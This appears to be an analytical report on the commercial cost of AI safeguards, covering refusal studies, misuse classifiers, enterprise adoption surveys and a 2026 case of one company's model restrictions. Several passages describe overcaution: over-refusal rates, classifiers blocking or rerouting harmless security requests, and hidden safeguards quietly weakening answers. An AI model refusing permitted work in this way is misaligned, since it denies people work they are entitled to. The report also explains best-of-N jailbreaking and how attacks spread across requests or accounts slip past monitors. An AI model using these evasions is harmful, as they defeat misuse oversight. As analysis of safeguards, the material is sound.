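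GPT-5 was the exception, refusing sensitive questions 2.9 points less often than harmless ones, and it gave the most accurate answers of the 26 models. Zahraei and colleagues credit the way developers train a model rather than its size, because larger models didn't have consistently smaller gaps. GPT-5's results show that a commercial model can answer these questions accurately without refusing many of them, but they don't establish whether OpenAI's safety training made the model less useful, because nobody outside the company can test the same model without that training.

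Pasch (2025) studied how people react to refusals, using nearly 50,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors choose between the answers of two unnamed models. He separated ethical refusals from technical ones, in which the model lacked an ability such as browsing the web. Ethical refusals won far less often than normal answers, and less often than technical refusals. Visitors were more forgiving when the request was highly sensitive, such as one involving something illegal, and when the refusal was detailed and fitted the request.

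This is good evidence that refusals annoy the people who receive them. But visitors to Chatbot Arena pay nothing and bear none of the loss if an answer causes harm. A bank might be glad that its chatbot refused to help a customer hide income from the tax office, even if the customer disliked it. Pasch's result also combines mistaken refusals with correct ones, and only the mistaken ones are clearly bad for everybody.

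### What filters cost

A misuse classifier does not change the model's parameters, so its tax under the formula is zero. However, it uses computing power and blocks some harmless requests. Anthropic has published figures for both effects for its Constitutional Classifiers, which screen requests and answers using a written list of permitted and forbidden content.

| | Added computing cost | Harmless or ordinary traffic affected |
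|---|---|---|
| **First version, 2025** | 23.7% | Refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points |
| **Later version, 2026** | About 1% | 0.05% of requests refused |

The later version saves computing power by running a small check on all traffic and a more computationally demanding one only on exchanges that look suspicious. A supplier that spends $100 million a year running its models would have paid about $24 million for the first version and $1 million for the later one. A customer who sends a million ordinary requests a month would have seen about 3,800 extra refusals with the first version and 500 with the later one.

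These are Anthropic's own measurements, and the company benefits if customers think its filters are cheap. If the measurements are roughly right, a filter can wrongly flag far fewer harmless tasks than the screen in the earlier example, which flagged 5 percent of them. The measurements also weaken the argument that competition will force companies to drop their filters, because a rival gains little by saving 1 percent of its computing costs.

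As with other safeguards, a low average refusal rate can still mean many refusals for a few customers. If all 500 refusals fell on a laboratory that sends 5,000 requests a month, it would lose a tenth of its requests. The effect on customers also depends on how much a company decides to block, so figures for a filter aimed at one kind of weapon don't apply to a broad filter on cybersecurity.

### When a safety score measures capability

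The claim that safer models are more useful also depends on how researchers measure safety. *Safetywashing* (Ren et al., 2024) combined many models' scores on general tests into one capability score per model, then checked how closely each safety benchmark correlated with it. Many correlated closely, including a well-known test of truthfulness. Others didn't, and more capable models were more dangerous by some measures, such as a test of knowledge useful for making weapons.

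If a safety benchmark mostly measures capability, its scores will rise as models become more capable, whether or not anybody worked on safety. A company could then cite rising safety and usefulness scores as evidence that the two go together, even though both mostly reflect capability. InstructGPT's higher truthfulness score may reflect capability rather than safety, but size alone can't explain it because the models compared had the same design.

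A property linked to capability can still be valuable. Customers want truthful models, and ordinary competition will probably produce them. Progress on truthfulness is therefore weak evidence about whether companies will pay for safeguards that competition wouldn't produce on its own.

### Why none of these scores measures revenue

Test scores don't measure how much customers would pay for better performance. A 5-point drop in following instructions may cost a supplier of refund agents half its sales, while the same drop in advanced mathematics may cost it nothing. The preference studies are closer to measuring what customers value, but their participants choose between two free answers, which is different from deciding whether to renew a contract. None of the studies includes price, a rival's offer, or a finance department that would reject an agent without limits.

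An AI company could run a randomised experiment to measure how a restriction affects revenue. It would offer some firms a model with the restriction and others the same model without it, at the same price, and track each firm's spending for a year. It would have to assign everyone at a firm to the same version, because colleagues share accounts and compare results. It would also need to include firms that hadn't yet bought anything, since existing customers have already accepted the current restrictions.

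Some restrictions may be valuable mainly because buyers know about them. To separate the effect of this knowledge from the restriction's effect on the model's answers, the company could describe the restriction in detail to half of the firms in each group and only briefly to the rest. If the restriction raised sales only among firms that had read the detailed description, its commercial value would come from reassuring buyers.

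To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in renewals from 90 to 88 percent, the company would need about 3,800 firms in each group of the experiment. Detecting a change in revenue would be harder, because most revenue comes from a few very large customers.

To measure how blocking harmless requests affects sales, a company could compare two filters that catch the same dangerous requests but differ in how many harmless ones they block. This would avoid switching off a filter against biological weapons for a random half of its customers, which no responsible company would do. Anthropic could have run this comparison when it replaced its first classifiers with the later ones. If it had moved randomly chosen firms to the new version a few months early, the difference in spending between those firms and the rest would have shown how much revenue it lost to the old version's extra refusals.

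## Whether lack of control is what holds companies back

If companies would buy much more AI once they could control it, suppliers of restricted AI have a large potential market. Lack of control could stop a company from using AI at all, or stop one that already uses AI from trusting it with bigger jobs. The evidence for the second effect is much better.

### What executives say

Deloitte's *State of AI in the Enterprise* (2026) reports that 74 percent of companies plan to deploy AI agents within two years, but only 21 percent have a mature model for governing them. Deloitte surveyed 3,235 senior leaders in 24 countries in August and September 2025.

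The gap between these figures is less alarming than it looks, because the 74 percent is a forecast and the 21 percent describes governance today. Respondents answered the question "To what extent is your organization utilizing agentic AI in its operations?" for both today and two years ahead. While 74 percent expected at least moderate use in two years, 23 percent already had it, so the fair comparison is between 23 and 21 percent. The share of companies using agents at least moderately without mature governance could be anywhere from 2 percent, if every company with mature governance was also using agents that much, to 23 percent, if none was. Deloitte doesn't publish the overlap or the wording of the governance question.

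Deloitte also asked which AI risks most concerned each company. Data privacy and security came first at 73 percent, followed by legal and regulatory compliance at 50 percent, and oversight and the quality of models' output at 46 percent each. But every company surveyed already had at least one AI system in daily use, so none of these worries had kept it from using AI. Leaders said workers' lack of skills most hinders them from building AI into existing work.

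A survey for the consultancy EY asked more directly about obstacles to agents. According to CIO Dive, nearly nine in ten of 500 American decision-makers identified at least one obstacle, mainly cybersecurity, data privacy, a lack of regulation and gaps in company policy. This is better evidence for the control claim, but more than 60 percent also agreed that employees' fear of losing their jobs would stifle adoption. Counting obstacles also treats one that adds two weeks of review the same as one that ends a project.

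A smaller survey, Deloitte and the University of Hong Kong's *AI Adoption in Enterprise*, points the other way. It asked just over 100 top executives why AI had fallen short. Half blamed organisation and culture, 47 percent execution, 39 percent technical problems and 26 percent risk and compliance. With so few respondents, the gap between organisational and technical problems could easily be chance, but the gap between organisational problems and risk and compliance is too large for that.

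In Tinkoff and colleagues' survey for McKinsey, which ran from May 4 to June 8, 2026, 40 percent of companies with at least $1 billion in revenue reported scaling up agents in at least one business function, compared with 27 percent a year earlier. Among smaller companies, the share stayed at 22 percent. Large companies have more to lose from a rogue agent and more lawyers who might object to the risk, so a general fear of losing control should have slowed them most. However, they can also afford more people to supervise agents.

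Deloitte, EY and McKinsey all sell advice on governing AI, so they benefit if executives think their companies lack governance. They also sell help with training and reorganisation, so the Deloitte and HKU result suits Deloitte too. None of them benefits if companies wait. EY's head of AI for the Americas told CIO Dive that companies holding back on agents "are going to regret that".

### Why some companies use no AI

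Consultants mostly survey companies that already use AI, while official statistics also cover those that don't. Eurostat's *The use of artificial intelligence (AI) technologies in the European Union* (2026) reports that 20 percent of EU businesses with at least ten employees used AI in 2025, up from 8.1 percent in 2023.

The EU figures on reasons for not using AI cover only businesses that had considered it, as BCCI's *Why companies that considered AI decided against it* explains. AI World also reports the figure for cost. Germany's statistics office, Destatis, asked similar businesses the same question a year earlier. Its *Reasons against the use of artificial intelligence technologies, by employment size class* (2025) breaks down the answers by number of employees.

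| Reason for not using AI | EU, 2025 | Germany, 2024 | Germany, 250 or more employees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lack of expertise | 70.3% | 71% | 70% |
| Unclear legal consequences | 53.6% | 58% | 58% |
| Data protection and privacy | 52.7% | 53% | 57% |
| Too expensive | 38.4% | 28% | 24% |
| Not useful | 17.8% | 21% | 12% |

The eight reasons in the German statistics don't include AI being unreliable or hard to control, so the survey can't rule out that lack of control holds companies back. The closest reasons are legal and privacy concerns, which more than half of the businesses share. Better logs might ease some of these concerns, but so could a clearer law on who pays for an AI's mistakes, without any change to the product.

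A lack of skills is also the top obstacle in other surveys. Cyprus Mail's *Firms boost AI use but skills shortages hold back progress* (2026) describes a study of euro-area firms in which it ranked ahead of privacy, ethics and compatibility with existing systems. In an OECD survey of small and medium-sized firms, half named a shortage of skills, 40 percent named maintenance costs and 26 percent named rules they couldn't understand, according to The Next Web's *Why EU business AI adoption is rising and still not catching up*.

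A lack of skills can partly be a lack of control. If nobody at a company knows how to set an agent's permissions or read its log, the company can't control the agent, however controllable it is in principle. Such a company might pay extra for an agent with sensible limits built in, which would help suppliers of restricted AI, but the official statistics don't test this. They also contain little about firms that never considered AI. The euro-area study found that smaller firms are more likely to think AI irrelevant to their work, and adding controls such as an approval step won't change that.

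### How companies limit the agents they use

The best evidence on what companies do is *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025). Between April and November 2025, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues interviewed the teams behind 20 agents and surveyed developers, 86 of whom had an agent in production or a pilot.

Developers give most of these agents limited autonomy. Among the 60 agents whose developers said how many steps they take before a person intervenes, 68 percent take at most ten and 47 percent take fewer than five. In 16 of the 20 interview cases, the developers had fixed the order of the main tasks in advance. One agent that helps clinicians get insurance approval always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews whether the treatment is necessary, then identifies risks. It decides how to do each task but can't skip or add tasks.

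Teams also limit what an agent can access or change. One agent that diagnoses software failures can read the company's live systems but not change them, so it writes a report for an engineer. Another has the same access rights as the employee using it. About half of the agents in the survey serve only their company's staff, who can catch mistakes before a customer sees them.

Companies want control, but they mostly build it themselves. They used closed models in 17 of the 20 cases, and ten teams named leading models from Anthropic or OpenAI. They bought some of the most capable models on sale and added their own limits. This is evidence that customers want controls they can set themselves, but not that they want limits imposed by the supplier.

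We can also use the limits to estimate how much a more reliable agent could be worth. Suppose an agent at the retailer does a 40-step task, and a clerk checks its work every ten steps at a cost of $2 per check. If the agent became reliable enough to need only one check at the end, the retailer would save $6 per task, or $600,000 a year on 100,000 tasks. The saving would be smaller if the retailer also had other reasons for the stops. Pan and colleagues found that teams also limit steps because of how complex the problem is and how long an agent takes.

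Only 29 developers answered the survey question that asked them to rank their challenges. Eleven (38 percent) put "core technical performance" first, five (17 percent) put compliance and user trust first, and one (3 percent) put transparency and governance first. "Core technical performance" covers speed and the ability to handle more users as well as reliability.

Even so, developers seem to worry about different things from executives, who rank security and legal risk highest. This may be because executives have to answer for a data leak, while developers have to make the agent work. The sample may also contribute to the difference. If a legal department stopped a project before the pilot, the project's developers wouldn't be among the 86, so the survey probably understates how often security and legal concerns block an agent.

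### Whether reliability has kept up with capability

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* found that over two years of new models, agents' accuracy rose a good deal but their overall reliability improved only slightly. Companies could loosen these limits if reliability had improved as quickly as capability.

An agent can look impressive and still be unreliable, because a demonstration needs only one success. If each attempt at a task has an independent 80 percent chance of success, the agent will succeed at least once in five attempts 99.97 percent of the time. A company that needs the task done every morning needs all five attempts to succeed, and the chance of that is only 33 percent.

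Some aspects of reliability improved. Newer models' stated confidence matches their real success rate more closely, which helps a company decide what to check. Consistency hardly improved, and small models were often at least as consistent as large ones, perhaps because large models have more ways to attempt the same task. A company therefore can't count on buying the most capable model to get consistency.

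The models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic also had similar reliability scores. If none of the three is clearly more reliable, their market shares can't show how much customers would pay for reliability. But the comparison used only two sets of tasks, with one software setup for each, and a company might get better results with a setup built for its own work.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has another way to measure the gap. It times skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software, and then estimates how a model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. Its 80% horizon is the length it completes four times in five. A simplified version of the curve is

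p = 1 / (1 + t/h)

where p is the chance of success, t is how long the task takes a person, and h is the 50% horizon. Real models' curves can be steeper or flatter than this one. For a model with a 50% horizon of eight hours, it gives these results:

| Success rate the company needs | Longest task it can delegate |
|---|---|
| 50% | 8 hours |
| 80% | 2 hours |
| 95% | 25 minutes |
| 99% | 5 minutes |

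If the curve keeps its shape as models improve, doubling the 50% horizon doubles the horizon at every other success rate. The model can then do 16-hour tasks half the time, but a company that needs 99% success can delegate only ten-minute tasks, up from five-minute ones. This may be why some companies see little change in what they can delegate even when models are improving rapidly.

The 80% horizon is still a loose standard for tasks like paying invoices, where the retailer's unrestricted agent lost money even with a failure rate of 1 percent. Neither horizon reflects how much a failure costs, or whether the agent fails on predictable tasks or at random.

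### Whether money goes first where work is easy to check

A company can use an unreliable agent profitably if checking its work is cheap, so it would make sense for companies to spend first on work that is easy to check. Nobody has tested this inference directly, but Ramp's payment data fit it fairly well.

In November 2026, Kharazian published Ramp's first figures for AI spending by department. Engineering teams accounted for 72 percent of the October spending that Ramp could classify. Code is unusually easy to check because a computer can compile it and run tests on it within minutes. Pan and colleagues describe such quick feedback as rare. The developers of an AI agent for insurance, by contrast, may learn of its mistakes only when the company loses money or a patient's approval is late.

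Engineering might dominate for other reasons. The automatic checks that help companies supervise coding agents also help AI companies train them, so models may be better at code. Coding agents also use a lot of tokens, which raises the bill for each task. Ramp's biggest spenders are mostly venture-backed companies in technology, finance and technical services, many of which employ large numbers of engineers.

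The distribution is less lopsided when measured in agents instead of dollars. Among 69 deployed agents in Pan and colleagues' survey, 48 percent were in technology, 44 percent in finance and banking, and 42 percent in corporate services, with some in more than one. Tinkoff and colleagues found that companies were most often scaling agents in IT, knowledge management and software engineering. Knowledge management includes finding and summarising internal documents, and a compiler can't detect that a summary left out a crucial paragraph. Ease of checking may therefore affect how much a company spends on agents more than whether it uses them.

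Customer support is a harder case for the inference. Its share of classified spending rose from 0.8 percent in June to 13.3 percent in October, and Kharazian suggests this may be because companies were introducing chatbots. A fall in engineering spending can't explain the rise, because even if all other classified spending had halved, support spending would have grown more than ninefold. But a few large companies could be responsible, since they account for so much of the spending.

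A support chatbot usually answers without anyone checking the reply before it is sent, but most of its mistakes do little harm, it works within fixed rules, and it can pass a difficult customer to a person. Companies may be spending first on work where mistakes are easy to catch or do little harm. This broader explanation fits so many kinds of work that it is hard to disprove. Price could also explain the growth, because support can often use cheaper models than engineering.

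A more precise comparison would be between companies' spending on AI for engineering. If ease of checking drives that spending, companies that already had thorough automated tests should spend more per engineer than similar companies that didn't.

### Why worried companies deploy agents anyway

Executives say they worry about control, yet their companies deploy agents before they have mature governance. Some of the reported worry probably reflects how easy it is to tick a risk on a survey.

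The contradiction is also smaller if companies start with agents that need little governance. A company whose only agent takes five steps, can't change anything and reports to an engineer could truthfully tell Deloitte that its governance is immature and still have the agent under control. Deloitte says the most successful companies start with low-risk uses and develop their governance as they expand.

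Other companies are taking a risk. One AI leader Deloitte interviewed discovered that their company had no clear list of the AI systems it was running. A company may accept such risks because its rivals are moving fast, or because someone else would bear most of the loss.

Most of the agents in Pan and colleagues' study probably exist because companies started with low-risk uses, since the developers restrict the agents so tightly. But the study may make companies look more careful than they are. Many respondents came from events at the University of California, Berkeley, and from the researchers' own contacts, and companies with embarrassing agents had little reason to take part. The data are also a year old, and companies may have loosened their limits since.

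On this evidence, companies can buy their first agent without much control over it, but they need more control before they let agents do longer or riskier work. Better control would therefore mainly increase sales to existing customers. It would do less to win over the four in five European businesses that don't use AI, most of which have more basic problems to solve first.

### Price, data quality and unclear returns

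Price seems to limit heavy users more than it deters newcomers. In Tinkoff and colleagues' survey, 20 percent of respondents at organisations using AI said operating costs had constrained their use. High performers reported this about three times as often as everyone else for coding agents. The median firm in Kharazian's data spends $16.32 per employee per month on AI, compared with about $10,200 among the top 1 percent. The median firm probably has some reason other than price for not spending more.

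Lower prices may still greatly increase use. The average price per million tokens on Ramp fell by 21 percent in a month, while spending on tokens rose by 2.1 percent at OpenAI and 0.5 percent at Anthropic. These figures imply that companies bought roughly 28 percent more tokens. Some of that growth would have happened anyway, and the average price may have fallen partly because companies switched to cheaper models.

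The availability or quality of data is another common complaint, cited by 45 percent of the German businesses that had considered AI but weren't using it. Deloitte points out that companies often run pilots on cleaned-up data, separate from their other systems. Putting the same AI into production requires integration, security reviews, compliance checks and monitoring, and a project expected to take three months can take 18. Control is one of several requirements that companies face at this stage, so there may be no clear answer to which one holds them back.

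Reported returns on AI depend heavily on the survey question. CIO Dive reports that in EY's survey, 97 percent of senior leaders investing in AI had seen a positive return. In Tinkoff and colleagues' survey, only 37 percent credited AI with any of their organisation's operating profit, about the same as a year earlier. Benaich notes that even this figure is self-reported and doesn't estimate what profit would have been without AI. In Deloitte and HKU's survey, 45 percent of executives said returns were below expectations, and 36 percent couldn't estimate them.

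Disappointing returns can result from unreliable AI. If clerks have to recheck everything an agent does, the agent saves little money. An executive might report this as a poor return, a developer as a technical problem and a compliance officer as a lack of control.

Purchase data could separate these explanations better than another survey, because each predicts that spending will rise after a different event.

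| Main obstacle | What should raise spending | Where it should rise most |
|---|---|---|
| Price | The supplier cuts the price of the same model | Tasks that use the most tokens |
| Data quality | The company finishes cleaning up its records | Tasks that use those records |
| Unclear returns | A trial produces measured savings | Tasks similar to the trial |
| Lack of skills | The company hires or trains people to run AI | Tasks those people can supervise |
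| Lack of control | The supplier adds logs and approval steps at the same price | Tasks where mistakes are expensive |

Suppose a supplier gives new approval steps to a random half of its customers. Over six months, spending on agents that make payments rises by 30 percent in that half and by 10 percent in the other, so the approval steps added 20 percentage points of growth. Spending on product descriptions, where mistakes do little harm, should grow at about the same rate in both halves. If it also grows 20 points faster among customers with the approval steps, something else about the change is probably responsible, such as extra attention from the supplier's sales team.

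Ramp could attempt a rougher version with the payment data it already has, by checking whether a firm's AI spending grows faster after it first pays for software that monitors agents. But a firm might buy the monitoring because it already planned to use more AI, so faster growth wouldn't show that the monitoring caused it. Payment records also leave out companies that considered an agent and bought nothing, so only an experiment that included prospective customers could show whether lack of control kept them from buying.

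## How customers responded when Anthropic restricted its models

Without such an experiment, the best evidence is what customers do when a supplier imposes new limits. Anthropic imposed two such limits in June 2026, when it released its Claude Fable 5 model. A few months earlier, it had refused to allow certain military uses of its models, and the US government banned its products in response. Some customers objected in each case, but the number of firms paying Anthropic kept rising.

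### The limits on Claude Fable 5

Anthropic had held back its Mythos models over fears of cyberattacks, limiting access to about 50 vetted partners. Between April and June, those partners found more than 10,000 possible software flaws of high or critical severity, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5, a Mythos-class model*. On June 9, Anthropic released a new model, Mythos 5, only to vetted partners. It also put Fable 5, the same model with more safeguards, on general sale at twice the price of Anthropic's older Opus 4.8.

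One limit was a set of misuse classifiers covering cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and distillation (training another model on Claude's answers). When a classifier flagged a request as too risky, the request went to Opus 4.8 instead of the model the customer had chosen. Anthropic says this happened in fewer than 5 percent of sessions. Rerouting is milder than a refusal because the customer still gets an answer, but the answer comes from a weaker model.

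The other limit was a requirement to store data from Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for 30 days on every platform that offered the models. This overrode the zero data retention terms Anthropic had given some organisations, under which it stored none of their prompts or outputs. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that nothing changed for organisations without those terms.

### Why misuse monitoring needs stored data

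Anthropic made the rule because some attacks are visible only across many requests. In "best-of-N jailbreaking", an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden request in the hope that one gets past the safeguards. If each version has a 1 percent chance of succeeding, an attacker who sends 300 has a 95 percent chance of at least one success. A filter that judges each request separately and keeps no record of earlier ones cannot detect the repeated attempts.

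An AI company could catch this attack without storing text, by counting how many of each account's requests it blocks. Counting doesn't help when every request looks innocent. A criminal with stolen access to a retailer's account might ask for a script that lists the computers on a network, then one that copies a database, then a firm but polite email demanding payment. The retailer's staff could have an honest reason for each request, but the three together suggest extortion. To detect the pattern, the monitoring software needs the text of the earlier requests when the later ones arrive.

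Thirty days isn't a natural cut-off for storing data. An attacker who takes one step every ten days would never have more than about three steps in storage. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* (2026) points out that Anthropic argues for keeping data for "a meaningful period of time" but doesn't argue that it has to be 30 days.

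### Why regulated companies objected

A bank can accept this argument and still be unable to use the model. Once Anthropic stores the bank's data, it is another company holding sensitive information, so the bank has to notify its customers, rewrite contracts and satisfy its own storage rules.

Human review creates a further problem for the many companies that work under rules about who may see privileged legal documents, non-public financial information or reports on drug safety. Under the June rule, Anthropic's staff couldn't read stored conversations by default, but a small group of approved reviewers could read those that Anthropic's software flagged. Anthropic recorded each reading in a log that the reviewers couldn't alter. If a law firm sends 200,000 requests a month and the software wrongly flags 1 in 10,000, reviewers could read 20 of them a month, so the firm can no longer promise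 its clients that outsiders won't see their documents.

The retention rule raised costs for some customers and prevented others from using Fable 5. Suppose Fable 5 saves a bank $2 more per task than the best model available under zero data retention, and the new contracts and notices cost $3 million. The bank recovers that expense after 1.5 million tasks. But if the law forbids the bank to share the data, it can't use Fable 5, however large the saving.

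### The first three weeks

Metz's *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* quotes a report in which Anthropic predicted that its data retention rule would "be unpopular with customers who have come to expect zero retention". Anthropic added that the rule posed real risks to its business, especially if competitors didn't follow. It had little to gain by exaggerating these risks, so the forecast deserves more weight than Daniela Amodei's claim that guardrails drove demand. However, the two statements are about different limits and could both be right.

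The day after Fable 5 launched, Microsoft told its employees not to use it for work, according to Mentat's *Zero, with an asterisk* (2026). TechRadar's *Fable enterprise user data won't be retained by Anthropic* links to a report that attributes Microsoft's decision to concerns about data retention. Microsoft was still offering the model to other companies, but it isn't a typical customer, because it resells Claude through its cloud service and sells its own AI products.

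Security researchers complained more about the classifiers. According to robotwave's *AI Waves 13*, Valentina Palmiotti of IBM found that Fable 5 refused anything loosely related to cybersecurity, even reading a blog post. Another researcher, Matt Suiche, reported being "downgraded" to the older model just for asking for secure code. The classifiers examined everything in the model's context, including files and search results, so text written by somebody else could trigger them. Anthropic conceded that it had set the classifiers too strictly.

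Some safeguards were also invisible at first, weakening answers without telling the user, while the others openly refused or rerouted requests. Anthropic explained, as quoted by Willison, that attackers can probe a visible safeguard, so making one robust takes longer. Invisible safeguards let the company release the model sooner and with very few false alarms. Anthropic then apologised and called this "the wrong tradeoff".

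An invisible safeguard can damage trust even if it rarely affects an answer. If a model gives poor answers 5 percent of the time for ordinary reasons, and a hidden safeguard spoils another 0.1 percent, the safeguard causes only about 1 in 50 poor answers, but the user can't tell which ones. The research platform alphaXiv objected on these grounds, arguing that when an experiment fails, a researcher can't tell whether the idea, the way they carried it out or the AI company is to blame. Anthropic had made its model harder for customers to audit in order to protect outsiders.

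On the evening of June 12, three days after the launch, Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because of a US government export control. It restored Fable 5 on July 1, according to *If You Work in Law, Healthcare, or Finance, Read This* (Lutkus, 2026). Anthropic hadn't chosen this restriction and sent senior technical staff to Washington to argue against it, as Fortune (2026) reported. The withdrawal disrupted customers far more than either of the limits Anthropic had chosen, because companies that had built products on Fable 5 had to replace the model overnight.

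### Why Fable 5 sold less than expected

Ramp, whose payment records come mostly from fast-growing American firms, published the first public data on Fable 5's sales. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis* compares Fable 5's first month with that of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's leading model at the time.

| | Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Share of its supplier's tokens | 6% | 25% |
| Share of spending on its supplier's models | 11.4% | 23% |
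| Approximate price per million tokens | $10 | $5 |

In July, Fable 5 earned about 75 percent as much as GPT-5.6 Sol. It cost twice as much per token, so businesses bought only about three-eighths as many tokens of it. Fable 5 had a small share of spending on Anthropic's models, but the firms in this sample spent about one and a half times as much on Anthropic's models overall as on OpenAI's, so the gap in revenue is much smaller than the table might suggest.

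Ramp blames the price, concluding that most businesses didn't find the extra performance worth paying for. Opus 4.8 was available at half the price, although Anthropic reported that Fable 5 scored more than 10 percent higher on some tests. Anthropic also argued that a more intelligent model needs fewer attempts. Fable 5 would cost the same per task as Opus 4.8 if it used half as many tokens, but Anthropic based its claim about fewer attempts on feedback from early customers, and nobody had measured it independently.

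Companies were also worried about their AI bills before Fable 5 launched. A week earlier, Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) reported an AI consultant's story about a client that accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in one month. The story is hearsay, but the same article quotes a company founder who called the risk of businesses switching to cheaper models "existential". Mint reports that businesses realised they didn't need the most advanced models for most tasks, but also that some Claude users "balked at guardrails" on Fable 5.

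The classifiers can't directly explain much of the shortfall. If they moved 5 percent of Fable 5's work to Opus 4.8, removing them would have raised Fable 5's share of Anthropic's tokens only from 6 to about 6.3 percent. Their indirect effect could have been larger if security firms read the complaints and never tried the model. Anthropic's count of sessions wouldn't include those firms.

The effect of the retention rule is harder to judge from these figures. The rule affected only organisations with zero data retention, many of which are banks, hospitals and law firms. Ramp took its token figures from a product whose users are even more concentrated in technology than its usual sample. If few of those users had zero data retention, the rule can't have reduced their spending by much. For the same reason, Ramp's figures are a poor guide to how many banks refused to use the model.

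Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 on July 1, so the model's unavailability doesn't explain the July comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol. The suspension could still have reduced July sales. Anthropic had planned to include Fable 5 in paid subscriptions at no extra charge until June 22, but the suspension interrupted this offer after three days. Companies need time to test a model before moving important work to it, and some may have feared another withdrawal. Fortune quoted the cloud analyst David Linthicum as saying that relying on Anthropic clearly carried "regulatory risk."

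Price is the most likely main cause among the firms Ramp observes, because it affected every buyer, while Anthropic's limits affected only some. But Ramp didn't test its explanation against the others. That would require comparing Fable 5's sales among firms with similar budgets that differed only in whether they had zero data retention or did security work.

Few of the businesses that stayed away from Fable 5, for whatever reason, left Anthropic altogether. The share of American firms on Ramp that paid Anthropic rose 1.1 percentage points in July to 43.5 percent, while the share that paid OpenAI rose 0.23 points to 39.7 percent. A firm that disliked the data retention rule could keep using Anthropic's other models. Anthropic didn't apply the rule to its next Opus model either, according to Engadget's *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use*.

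*While OpenAI and Anthropic battle over data privacy* (Forlini, 2026) quotes an adviser to companies adopting AI, who said that many had an "almost allergic reaction" to the rule and that the industry "totally rejected it". He spoke anonymously because his company works closely with Anthropic. His anonymity makes the claim harder to check, but the business relationship gives him little reason to exaggerate. His account can be consistent with the Ramp AI Index, which would still count companies as Anthropic's customers if they rejected the rule by declining one model.

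### OpenAI's competing offer

Rivals soon used the rule against Anthropic. In July, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Palantir's, Alex Karp, warned companies against relying on the leading AI developers. Nadella said that businesses have to reveal their knowledge to use AI, in addition to paying for it. Both men's companies sell competing products, and Anthropic and OpenAI deny training on business customers' data, but many buyers already shared the concern.

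On August 19, OpenAI announced that it would keep offering zero data retention for its most advanced models. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted this offer with Anthropic's rule requiring data logs. But OpenAI hadn't given up on monitoring. In *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), OpenAI agrees with Anthropic that some serious risks become visible only across several interactions, and describes a system called Private Safety Processing, which it was testing with early customers.

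Under this system, the customer keeps the text on infrastructure it controls, or on OpenAI's servers under encryption keys that only the customer holds. Software compares related requests and looks for signs of misuse. If it finds any, OpenAI learns the type of activity and how serious it is, but its staff can't read the text. A customer who thinks OpenAI has made a mistake can send the relevant text as evidence.

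OpenAI was therefore competing on who holds the data, while promising monitoring similar to Anthropic's. According to the race argument, a rival will win customers by dropping a safeguard. OpenAI did offer the contract that Anthropic had withdrawn, but it also committed to building, at its own expense, a system that would restore some of the lost protection. Until that system was ready, OpenAI's checks under zero data retention examined each interaction separately.

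### How Anthropic moved the data to its customers

On September 1, thirteen days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. Anthropic credits more than 100 customers with helping to design the system, including every American bank that regulators consider important to the whole financial system. Help Net Security reported that eight members of a group representing the largest banks' security chiefs had worked on it for months. That work must have begun before OpenAI's announcement, so customer complaints probably mattered more than the announcement did. OpenAI may still have led Anthropic to move faster.

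Under the new design, a customer's prompts and outputs are stored in its own cloud account, encrypted with keys that the customer holds. The cloud company runs Anthropic's software, which occasionally scans the stored text for 15 minutes at a time. If the software finds something suspicious, the customer gets an alert with details and decides what to do. Anthropic also gets an alert, but according to Metz it can't see the related data.

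| | Who holds the stored text | Can software compare requests over time? | Who can read flagged text |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Zero data retention** | Nobody | No | Nobody |
| **Anthropic's June rule** | Anthropic or the cloud company | Yes | Approved Anthropic reviewers |
| **Enterprise Frontier Safeguards** | The customer | Yes | The customer |
| **OpenAI's Private Safety Processing** | The customer, or OpenAI under the customer's keys | Yes | The customer |

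Anthropic's new design keeps the 30-day requirement. Customers objected to giving the text to Anthropic, and Help Net Security concludes that they never objected to review itself, only to the reviewer. Wells Fargo said in a statement published by Anthropic that it keeps custody of its data "while Anthropic operates the detection".

Part of the monitoring also protects the customer. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* says some recent misuse involved stolen login credentials. A bank would want to know if a criminal was using its account, even if the criminal's targets were elsewhere. The system also watches for agents that act destructively without being told to. A bank gains less from detecting an employee's attempt to develop a biological weapon, but the same system monitors for that too.

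Outsiders may be somewhat less safe than under the June rule. Suppose a small company uses Claude to break into other companies' computers. The alert goes to that same company, which will ignore it. Anthropic knows that an alert occurred and can cut off access, but without the text it will struggle to tell a criminal from a legitimate security firm. Separate storage also makes it harder to detect an attacker who spreads the work over several companies' accounts, unless each part looks suspicious enough to raise an alert.

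Anthropic's most revealing concession was to let eligible customers use Fable 5 with zero data retention until the new system was ready. This exception lasted nearly three months, from September until an early version of the system arrived on November 23, even though Anthropic had said in June that detecting the most sophisticated misuse required stored data. Anthropic kept some protection, since its *Covered Models* limits the exception to customers' own internal business applications and allows the company to withdraw it. A large bank's internal tools are also a less likely source of attacks than an anonymous new account. Even so, Anthropic accepted a gap in its monitoring to avoid keeping these customers waiting.

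### The effect on Anthropic's revenue

Anthropic eased all of its customers' main complaints at about the same time. Its improved model, Fable 5.1, also arrived on September 1. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* estimates that typical work costs 25 percent less than on Fable 5, and the most tool-heavy work up to 45 percent less. It also reports about 60 percent fewer interventions by the cybersecurity classifiers in Anthropic's coding tool. By then, according to Anthropic, the biology classifiers flagged harmless questions about medicine and elementary biology 85 percent less often than at Fable 5's launch.

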